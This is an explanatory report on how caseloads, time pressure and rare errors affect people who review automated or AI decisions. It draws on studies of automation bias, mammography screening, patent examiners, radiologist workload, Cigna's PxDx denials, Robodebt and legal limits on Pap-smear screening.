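Automation bias can affect the first case of the day, whereas attention tends to decline the longer someone keeps watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Their experiments typically used brief signals, such as a blip on a radar screen, that observers miss if they look away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical screening is different because the image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An insurance refusal or a loan application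 also stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can reread it if they notice the lapse and have time.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, notes that vigilance falls with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. This supports limiting caseloads but does not establish what the limit should be.

Attention can also drift for reasons other than tiredness. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time, and examined how often their minds wandered. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. A bored reviewer may lose focus even early in the day, and a limit on daily hours would do little to prevent that.

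### Errors that hardly ever appear

Suppose the software is wrong in 1 percent of cases and a reviewer checks 200 cases a day. The reviewer encounters about two errors a day on average, and none on roughly one day in seven. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99 percent of the time.

People are bad at finding things this rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the experiment that started this line of research, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent. The reviewer in the example encounters about 500 errors in a working year, and would miss 35 of them at the lower rate and 150 at the higher one.

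A caseload limit doesn't change the proportion of cases that contain errors. If that proportion is 1 percent, lowering the limit from 200 cases a day to 100 means the reviewer sees one error a day instead of two, among half as many cases.

People seem to want more evidence before they act when the thing they are looking for is rare. For example, a reviewer might give each case a suspicion score out of 100 and override the software above 60. When errors are rare, the reviewer may start waiting for a score of 75, noticing the same warning signs as before but acting on fewer of them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift of this kind, with no clear change in people's ability to tell targets from everything else. They may have overestimated the shift, because smaller studies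 found bigger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had usable data.

Radiologists and airport screeners were not clearly less affected than novices, and people with unlimited time were not clearly less affected than people with under six seconds. The second result is only a weak reason to doubt that extra time would solve the problem, because the tasks with tight deadlines may also have been simpler.

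Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI decisions seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead start counting borderline cases as examples of a category when real examples become rare. A reviewer who did this would wrongly override the AI more often.

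Most of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures. Reading a medical file to find out why a refusal is wrong is a different task, so the 30 percent figure may not apply to it.

### Following an unfair recommendation

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a loan or a job. About a third decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic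 AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The summary leaves out how little the participants followed either system. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, or distrust of a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, so many of their overrides were mistakes, at least financially. Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access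 to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent.

Yet even this weak influence changed whom participants chose. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians.

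The experiment gave participants a financial reason to follow the generic AI. They earned more if the applicant they picked performed well but nothing for being fair, and the generic AI was more accurate, at about 91 or 92 percent against 85 for the fair one. Both figures may be too high because the researchers measured accuracy without separate test data. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

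Gaudeul and colleagues did not vary time, so their experiment doesn't show what effect more minutes per case would have had. But the participants already knew that the generic AI used gender and nationality. They had no rule for what to do about it and no reason to care, and looking longer at the same two applicants would not have given them either. Robodebt's staff were in a similar position. They had the power to stop a debt notice, but their managers wanted it sent.

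People followed biased advice more closely in a University of Washington experiment than in the European one. Their hiring choices mirrored the AI's racial bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. The AI's recommendation may have had more influence because little else separated those four, whereas applicants in the European experiment differed in education, income and interview scores.

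### Fewer readings per scan

The largest trial of people working with AI took place in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to a process in which AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

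With AI support, the number of readings fell by 44 percent and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, according to Sánchez. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that AI-supported screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers and ordinary screening 73.8 percent. Both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, so AI support did not raise the rate of false alarms. The 12 percent in AusDoc's headline is the reduction in cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, from 1.76 per 1,000 women without AI to 1.55 with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse.

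MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two without it for most scans. The trial changed the number of radiologists reading each scan but not each radiologist's caseload, so it doesn't show whether radiologists read better when they have fewer scans. If a clinic's ten radiologists each do 100 readings a day, cutting the total by 44 percent leaves 560. That is 56 each if all ten stay, but about 93 each if the clinic keeps only six.

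Sorting the scans may also have made the cancers easier to find. The highest-scoring scans are more likely to contain a cancer, so radiologists who know the score have more reason to expect one. The drawback is that cancers are even rarer among the low-scoring scans, which get only one reader.

None of these experiments varied caseload. Rosbach and colleagues varied only the time per case, and their countdown covered ten images in each round, or 100 seconds in all. They point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because a clock is running. A pathologist with a long list can skim the easy cases and save time for the hard ones, which a countdown on every image prevents. A long list also brings a growing queue and fatigue, which 100 seconds is too short to cause.

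### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to reduce automation bias is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports an online experiment in which people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers on the screen. Those who saw the AI's answer first were quicker, but they also relied on it more when it was wrong, both with and without the timers. Without the timers, the two groups were about equally accurate, so people who decided first must have made more mistakes of other kinds, presumably by rejecting more correct answers.

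Deciding first also takes longer. If an employer required it without lowering the daily quota, reviewers might make a careless first decision to save time. However, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists "cognitive forcing", which includes techniques like this one, among the measures with positive effects. Explanations of the AI's reasoning have a worse record because they often make people rely too much on the AI. Training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors who had learned about AI's limitations.

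The most promising way to help reviewers catch rare errors is to plant extra ones among the cases they check. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. When the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 150 ordinary screens and gave feedback on the planted ones, the students found 75.6 percent of the ordinary targets, up from 68.0 percent, with no clear rise in false alarms. Airports in many countries similarly project fake weapons into X-ray images of bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

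For the reviewer with 200 cases and two errors, adding 20 cases with planted errors would raise the share of wrong outputs from 1 percent to 10 percent. If the reviewer catches 15 of the 20, the employer can estimate a miss rate of about 25 percent for errors of that kind, which it can't do from an override log. But an employer can only plant errors it has thought of. In another of Becker's experiments, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared among the planted targets.

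Planted errors can also make people too suspicious. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment with 290 people who labelled images of blood cells, without AI advice or a time limit. One cell in five was cancerous. Some images were test cases with feedback. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in these test cases from 20 to 50 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues had seen the same trade-off years earlier. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, they tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these also increased false alarms.

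More wrong overrides could be a serious drawback for people reviewing AI outputs, because nearly all the outputs they see are correct. If a reviewer sees 198 correct outputs and two errors a day, a rise of four percentage points in wrong overrides would add about eight a day. Cutting the miss rate from 30 to 20 percent would catch one more error every five days. The trade might still be worth making for Medicare refusals, where a wrong override costs the programme money and a missed error can leave a patient without treatment.

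Epping and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this problem. They asked people how likely each cell was to be cancerous, then used the test cases to correct for their tendency to guess too low. The average of nine people's corrected answers missed about 9 percent of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the others. Simple yes-or-no votes by nine people missed 28 percent. However, few employers would pay nine people to check each insurance refusal.

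Whether a second reader helps depends on what happens when the readers disagree. In an older experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51 percent of cancerous cells when only one cell in ten was cancerous. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because the typical voter was wrong about those cells. Letting either reader stop an output, as the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches does, works better. Two people who each miss 51 percent would together miss 26 percent if their mistakes were unrelated. The gain is probably smaller, since both readers become reluctant to object when the cases they are looking for are rare. Becker and colleagues report that having two people search reduced the effect of rarity in one study but not in another.

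The AI can also serve as an extra reader. In a breast screening study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan to a group discussion even if both had cleared it. This worked better than conventional reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Hiding the AI's result kept the radiologists from anchoring on it when they read the scans, but the arrangement adds discussions without removing any readings.

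Forcing people to slow down has had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a delay before each answer failed to remove the effect of rarity, while Caruso and colleagues cite one in which a delay reduced it. A rule setting a minimum time per case might therefore achieve little if reviewers just wait for the extra time to pass.

Breaks are the obvious remedy for declining attention. Becker and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could use planted targets to see when someone's performance drops and they need a break. They did not test this, but it would let supervisors time breaks according to a reviewer's performance instead of a fixed number of cases.

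## Records of working reviewers: time per case and errors

Unlike a single laboratory session, workplace records cover months or years of real decisions, but researchers first have to work out which of those decisions were wrong.

### Promotion leaves patent examiners with less time

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office reads a patent application, searches earlier patents and publications for the same idea, and decides whether the invention deserves a patent. The office allots hours for each application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotment by about 10 to 15 percent, so an examiner at grade GS-14 gets roughly half as much time as one at GS-7 for the same application.

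In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these cuts to study what reviewers do when they have less time. They collected 1.4 million applications filed in or after March 2001 and decided by July 2012, and followed about 9,000 examiners through their promotions.

Researchers expected hurried patent examiners to grant more patents. An examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting an application has to grant it, and granting requires almost no written justification. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes much longer, because the examiner often has to find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Reviewers of AI outputs face a similar imbalance when they must give written reasons for overriding an output but not for approving it.

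| Pay grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
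| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68 percent of all applications. Their grant rates rose with every cut in hours, with no obvious point at which the time becomes too short. The relationship between nursing workload and deaths has no obvious threshold either.

Experience could also explain the rise in grant rates, if examiners get better at recognising good inventions or become lazier over time. Frakes and Wasserman therefore compared each examiner's grant rates at different grades. Because examiners spend different lengths of time at each grade, the researchers could separate the effect of a promotion from that of another year in the job. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while examiners stayed at the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's rate was more than 5 points below its level on arrival. Long experience seems to make examiners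 stricter, so it can't explain the jumps.

Higher pay doesn't explain the increases in grant rates either, because examiners get raises within a grade without losing any hours, and their grant rates didn't keep climbing with those raises. Senior examiners also didn't get better applications, since supervisors generally assign them at random within a technology.

Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation for the rise in grant rates. The last two promotions let examiners sign off more of their own decisions, and they may grant more patents when nobody checks their decisions. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Rejections for obviousness, which take the longest, fell the most. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks at the earlier grades too.

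A higher grant rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors, so the researchers looked at 172,103 American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices allowed 44 percent of these inventions. After adjusting for experience, the share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners. The foreign offices make mistakes too, but the result suggests that the extra American patents were weaker than average.

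Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as much time as a GS-7 examiner gets would lower the grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. They later argued that doubling everyone's time would lower it by 19 points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). The second estimate is less certain, because doubling would give junior examiners far more time than anyone in the table had.

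This is the strongest workplace evidence that reviewers with less time per case more often make the decision that takes less work. Employers can't use it to work out how many minutes an AI reviewer needs, because the examiners had between 10 and 45 hours for each application in the two fields shown and weren't checking a machine's recommendation.

### Radiologists on busy shifts

Radiologists' work is more like AI review, because they look through dozens of cases a day for the few that need action. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate at a Large Academic Medical Center* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) covers 16 specialists who read brain and spine scans at an American hospital between 2014 and 2020. On shifts with 19 or fewer scans, the hospital recorded 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans. The rate was 1.88 on shifts with 20 to 28 scans and 2.60 on shifts with 29 or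 more.

The hospital found these errors in two ways. A computer gave radiologists three randomly chosen scans to re-read on each clinical shift, and staff checked every amended report. Other radiologists then confirmed each suspected error, for a total of 643, or 2.36 per 1,000 scans. Ivanovic and colleagues cite major error rates of 2 to 6 percent in radiology generally, so the hospital probably recorded at most about one error in eight.

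The comparison between shifts is fair only if errors on busy and quiet days were equally likely to be discovered, and they may not have been. For example, if patients scanned on busy days were more likely to have another scan later, radiologists would have had more chances to notice errors made on those days.

Measured error rates depend heavily on how researchers look for errors. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists through analysis of correction rates in emergency radiology reports*, reviewers corrected 25 percent of junior radiologists' daytime reports and 22 percent of their night reports. Junior staff make more mistakes and some corrections are probably minor, but neither fact seems enough to explain a rate about a hundred times the American hospital's.

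Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of somewhere between 19 and 26 scans per shift. They found these numbers by searching for the cutoffs that best separated high-error shifts from low-error ones. The best single cutoff was after 26 scans, the best two were after 19 and 28, and the best three were after 24, 66 and 90. A search like this produces a cutoff even if errors rise smoothly, so the study supports lighter shifts better than it supports any particular limit.

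The rate was highest, at 3.03 per 1,000, on shifts with 67 to 90 scans. That is 126 percent above the lowest rate, although the paper gives the difference as 226 percent. The rate fell to 2.07 on shifts with 91 or more scans, but such shifts were too rare for a reliable estimate.

Suppose a department has 90 scans a day for 250 days a year. At the study's rates, two radiologists reading 45 each would make about 58 recorded errors a year, and five reading 18 each would make about 30. If the lighter workload causes the improvement, adding three radiologists would prevent about 28 recorded errors a year, and probably many more unrecorded ones.

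The study may not isolate the effect of scan volume, because the researchers did not adjust for the difficulty of the scans or the length of the shift, which ranged from 6 to 12 hours. Radiologists read more scans on long shifts, but they also get more tired. Busy shifts could also contain a larger share of simple scans, in which case the study would understate the effect of volume.

An earlier study of the same hospital handled some of these problems better. For *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors at a Large Tertiary-Care Academic Medical Center* (2023), Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues compared 564 misread scans with 1,019 correctly read ones, matched by radiologist and type of scan. The misread scans came from shifts averaging 50.0 scans, and the correctly read ones from shifts averaging 45.4. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers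 accounted for weekends, emergencies, trainees and reading time. On weekends alone, however, they found no link between volume and errors.

*Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, a much larger study, covers 2.9 million scans that a remote radiology company handled, with 4,294 major errors. Shifts with at least one major error averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 for all shifts. This comparison can easily exaggerate the effect of volume, because a radiologist who reads more scans has more chances to make an error even if the risk per scan never changes.

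Imagine one shift with 20 scans and another with 180. The average is 100 scans per shift, but 90 percent of the scans are in the busy one. If every scan has the same risk, 90 percent of the errors will be there too, and the average error will come from a shift with 164 scans. The general formula is:

average volume of the shifts where errors occur = average volume of all shifts + (variance ÷ average volume)

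The company's shifts averaged 67.6 scans with a standard deviation of 60.2, so the formula gives 67.6 + 53.7 = 121, close to the 119 the researchers observed. These averages are therefore no evidence that busier radiologists make more errors per scan.

The same study's result on hours worked is more convincing. Errors occurred, on average, about nine hours into the shift, and they peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. If radiologists read at a steady pace through a 12-hour shift and never tired, the average would be six hours. But the summary doesn't give the number of scans read each hour, and reading more scans late in the shift would produce some of the same pattern.

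Some professional bodies have recommended limits despite the uncertainty. Ivanovic and colleagues report that Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended in 2012 that a radiologist read at most six CT or MRI scans an hour, or two if they are complex. The Japanese College of Radiology recommended at most four an hour in 2022. Over eight hours, those limits allow 48 simple scans in Britain and 32 in Japan, both more than the 19 to 26 that the American researchers want. The American College of Radiology had no such guideline.

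### Faster reading of mammograms

The best evidence against assuming that speed causes errors comes from English breast screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed 360 experts reading mammograms from 1.07 million women to see whether the experts got worse as they read more without a break of at least 20 minutes.

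The experts took an average of 74 seconds per woman at the start of a session and 55 seconds by the 200th woman. Their cancer detection rate did not change significantly. They asked for further tests on 4.7 percent of women at the start and 3.2 percent by the 200th, so false alarms became rarer.

Two experts read each woman's mammograms independently. In half of the trial, they worked through the list in opposite orders, so the first expert's early cases were the second expert's late ones. Both sped up and asked for fewer further tests as they went, so easier cases late in a session don't explain these changes.

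The study can't rule out a small decline in detection. For every five extra women, the odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998, with a margin of error from 0.994 to 1.0008. If that compounds over 100 women, the best estimate is a fall of about 4 percent in the odds, with a margin of error from an 11 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. The English result is therefore compatible with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, described by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, in which experts detected 5 percent fewer cancers over the first 100 cases.

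The English experts chose when to take breaks, and some probably stopped when they felt tired. A reviewer with a quota and a growing queue may not have that choice. The study supports letting experts set their own pace within a session, but it doesn't show that they could safely review twice as many cases a day.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, an American health insurer, uses a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether claims meet its payment requirements. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the system let Cigna's doctors refuse a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. They refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica figures cited in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*.

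At that speed, doctors would have spent 100 hours on all 300,000 refusals. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports a claim that one medical director refused 60,000 in a month, which would take 20 hours. Even if only three clinicians had handled the refusals in the Medicare pilot, they would have had about 200 times as long for each one.

Cigna disputes the description. It said in a statement that PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", and follows a process that is standard in the industry (InsuranceNewsNet, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). Its lawyers called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits misunderstood how and when Cigna uses the system (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly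 rejecting claims*).

Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for workload. A doctor who confirms a list of mismatches from a simple rule does much the same job as one who confirms a language model's list, and can skip the checking just as easily.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that PxDx rejected their claims automatically and that Cigna let its doctors approve refusals in batches. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. Courthouse News reported that the judge dismissed three plaintiffs' claims because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their bills. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible enough to proceed.

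Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) recording this listed two who remained. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their request for a class action by 29 October. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. By the time of the proposal, Cigna had given the plaintiffs nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, so a trial could produce much better evidence about how its doctors worked than the 1.2-second average.

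### Robodebt had less human checking, and targets for more debts

People often cite Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt system, as an example of staff approving a machine's mistakes. Its designers had also removed much of the checking. Previously, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the government's figure or have a debt raised against them, according to the royal commission's report as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, an association for self-employed people.

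The figure was often wrong because the system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses their job and claims benefits for the other 13. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, when they had correctly reported no income. However long an officer studied that average, they would need a payslip or a call to the employer to find the mistake.

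In its response to the royal commission, the Australian Government cites 681,292 reviews under one version of the Robodebt scheme from early 2017. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022) reported evidence given to the royal commission by Karen Harfield, who was in charge of customer compliance at the department. She said senior staff resisted an overhaul because government budget targets required more interventions. If the department had required officers to confirm each debt with an employer and limited the number of cases per officer, it would have had to hire thousands of people or send far fewer notices.

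### Approval rates and review times can mislead

Careful and careless reviewers can agree with the software equally often, so the agreement rate, which employers usually look at first, doesn't show whether reviewers are checking properly. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 refusals and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who overrides exactly those 20 approves 98 percent, and so does one who overrides 20 correct refusals at random. Similarly, a person who approves 98 of every 100 actions that an AI coding agent proposes could be an excellent reviewer or a useless one.

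The approval rate can show how well reviewers catch errors once the employer knows how often the software is wrong. If an independent audit finds errors in 5 percent of refusals and reviewers override only 1 percent of refusals, reviewers are missing at least four-fifths of the errors. Without the audit, a rising approval rate could just mean that the software has improved.

Refusal rates have the same weakness. The insurance broker NFP, in *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, cites a US Senate committee report that found insurers' growing use of claims software had contributed to a surge in refusals to cover care after a hospital stay. The surge doesn't show whether reviewers had stopped checking the software's decisions or had checked them and agreed with software that applied stricter rules.

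Appeals provide some evidence about errors, but only in the cases that people appeal. Axios reports that Cigna's customers won about 80 percent of their appeals. If people appealed 1 percent of 300,000 refused claims, they would win 2,400 of 3,000 appeals. That would show that 0.8 percent of all the refusals were wrong and leave 297,000 untested. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the untested refusals may have been wrong less often. But many people with good cases give up.

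Review times are difficult to interpret because hard cases take longer and also produce more mistakes. In the matched study of brain and spine scans, radiologists spent an average of 16.3 minutes on scans they misread and 14.8 minutes on scans they read correctly, so a longer review was not necessarily a more careful one. The times also included phone calls and interruptions, because Ivanovic and colleagues measured from when the radiologist finished the previous report.

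Very different ways of working can produce the same average time per case. A doctor who takes 0.2 seconds to confirm each of 99 claims and spends 100 seconds on the last one averages about 1.2 seconds per claim. A doctor who glances at a list of 50 claims for a minute and approves them together also averages 1.2 seconds.

A very short review time can prove that a reviewer skipped a step, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Whether Cigna's reviews were inadequate therefore depends partly on whether the doctors had to read the file or only confirm that Cigna never pays for the test for the patient's diagnosis. The plaintiffs argue that California law required a physician to review each claim individually, according to Akin Gump's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions*.

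A better test is to have independent experts decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the first reviewer's answer. The employer can then compare error rates on busy and quiet days. If it also assigns cases to reviewers at random, as the patent office mostly does, harder cases are less likely to distort the comparison. The public records from the Medicare pilot aren't detailed enough for this.

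### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI refuse care as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. This requirement makes it harder for an insurer to defend a refusal by a doctor who did not open the patient's file.

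SB 1120 does not set a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per clinician. An insurer could give one doctor 50 or 500 refusals a day, and a patient would have to show that the doctor hadn't considered the required information. Medicare's pilot doesn't set these limits either.

A government agency can allot time according to difficulty. The patent office gives examiners more than twice as long for an artificial intelligence application as for one on compound tools. But these hours are part of a production quota, so an examiner who needs longer has to make up the time elsewhere. Frakes and Wasserman also found that, apart from two hours added to every application in 2010, the allotments had hardly changed since 1976.

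## Cervical screening: an existing legal limit on checking AI output

Cervical screening is one of the few jobs in which US law caps the number of cases per person. In a Pap test, a clinician collects cells from a patient's cervix, and laboratory staff check them for changes that could turn into cancer. Most of these staff are cytotechnologists, or screeners. A slide can hold 5,000 to 100,000 cells, and only a few may be abnormal. A pathologist also examines any slide the screener finds suspicious. Usually nobody looks again at slides the screener clears, although laboratories recheck at least 10 percent of them.

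### A number chosen by consensus

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on several women who were harmed after laboratories wrongly cleared their Pap tests. *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012) reports that screeners at some of those laboratories examined about 200 slides a day or more. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) describes laboratories of that period that paid screeners by the case or gave them quotas of more than 200. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in 1988, and the regulations that followed limited screeners to 100 slides in no less than eight hours.

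*Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) attributes the number chosen for the limit to expert consensus. Birdsong, presenting for a consortium of cytology organisations, said there was no robust data to base it on, "but clearly a limit was needed". That seems fair, since waiting for proof would have left the 200-slide quotas in place.

The rule limits speed as well as volume. A hundred slides in eight hours allows an average of 4.8 minutes each, and someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, told Paxton that a laboratory with one slide a year could break the rule by examining that slide too quickly. A person's total includes slides from every laboratory where they work.

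Each screener also has a personal limit, which cannot exceed 100. The laboratory's technical supervisor must base it on the screener's own performance and reassess it every six months. Under New York's version of the rule, set out in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), supervisors compare the screener's findings with a pathologist's, compare the screener's results with the laboratory's overall figures, and have someone re-examine 10 percent of the slides the screener cleared.

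In practice, the personal limits may have little effect. Bredt estimated in 2010 that 95 to 99 percent of screeners had their limit set at the legal maximum. Either nearly all screeners can safely work at that rate, or supervisors treat the maximum as the default.

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, also regulates laboratories and enforces the limit through inspections. If a screener exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide that person examined that day. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch a breach by itself. Staff notice when someone passes 100 slides, but few calculate whether 60 slides in four hours was too many.

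Ann Moriarty, who chaired a national committee of pathologists on the subject, told Paxton that workload limits were one of the main reasons screening had improved since 1988. She offered no before-and-after figures, and other reforms began at the same time. She also worried that laboratories would treat the maximum workload as a quota.

### When machines began choosing what to look at

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System. The machine scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the screener to check. If all 22 look normal, the screener can clear the slide. If any looks abnormal, the screener has to do a full manual review, examining the whole slide under the microscope. In 2008 the FDA approved a similar machine, the FocalPoint GS, which picks ten fields.

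The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with the first machine and 170 with the second. *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012) explains how these limits were set. During the manufacturers' trials, staff recorded how many slides each screener examined and for how many hours. The analysts discarded days of less than four hours and the data of any screener whose accuracy fell. They then took an hourly rate at the 85th to 90th percentile and multiplied it by eight.

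The limits therefore describe a fast screener who never takes a break or gets tired. *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening* (Elsheikh, 2012) reports that the screener with the highest average in the ThinPrep trial, equivalent to 230 slides in a full day, screened for only 4.2 hours a day, or about 121 slides. Nobody in the FocalPoint trial averaged more than five hours a day. The trials also left out the time screeners normally spend checking a patient's history and entering results. Discarding the less accurate screeners kept careless speed from raising the limits, but it also meant the limits reflected people who had coped well.

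The manufacturers' instructions were unclear about how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review, and Gagnon (2012) notes that inspectors found laboratories miscalculating workload. One method counted every slide once, which was reasonable if about 22 percent of slides needed a full review, as in the ThinPrep trial. But a laboratory where half the slides needed one could assign 200 slides, including 100 full reviews that would fill an eight-hour day by themselves.

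Faison worked out a better limit by assuming that a full manual review takes 4.8 minutes. In a day of 200 slides, 44 of them with full reviews, the time left for the selected fields would be:

(480 − 44 × 4.8) ÷ 200 = 1.34 minutes per slide

Faison rounded this to 1.35 minutes and added it to the 4.8 minutes for a full review, so a slide that needs both takes 6.15 minutes. If 60 slides need both, they take 369 minutes of an eight-hour day. The remaining 111 minutes are enough for 82 other slides, which makes the screener's limit 142 slides instead of 200. The same times roughly reproduce the FocalPoint limit of 170, which Faison took as a sign that they were sound. But the 4.8 minutes is an eight-hour day divided by the legal limit of 100 slides, so the whole calculation depends on the original consensus.

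### The 2010 counting rule

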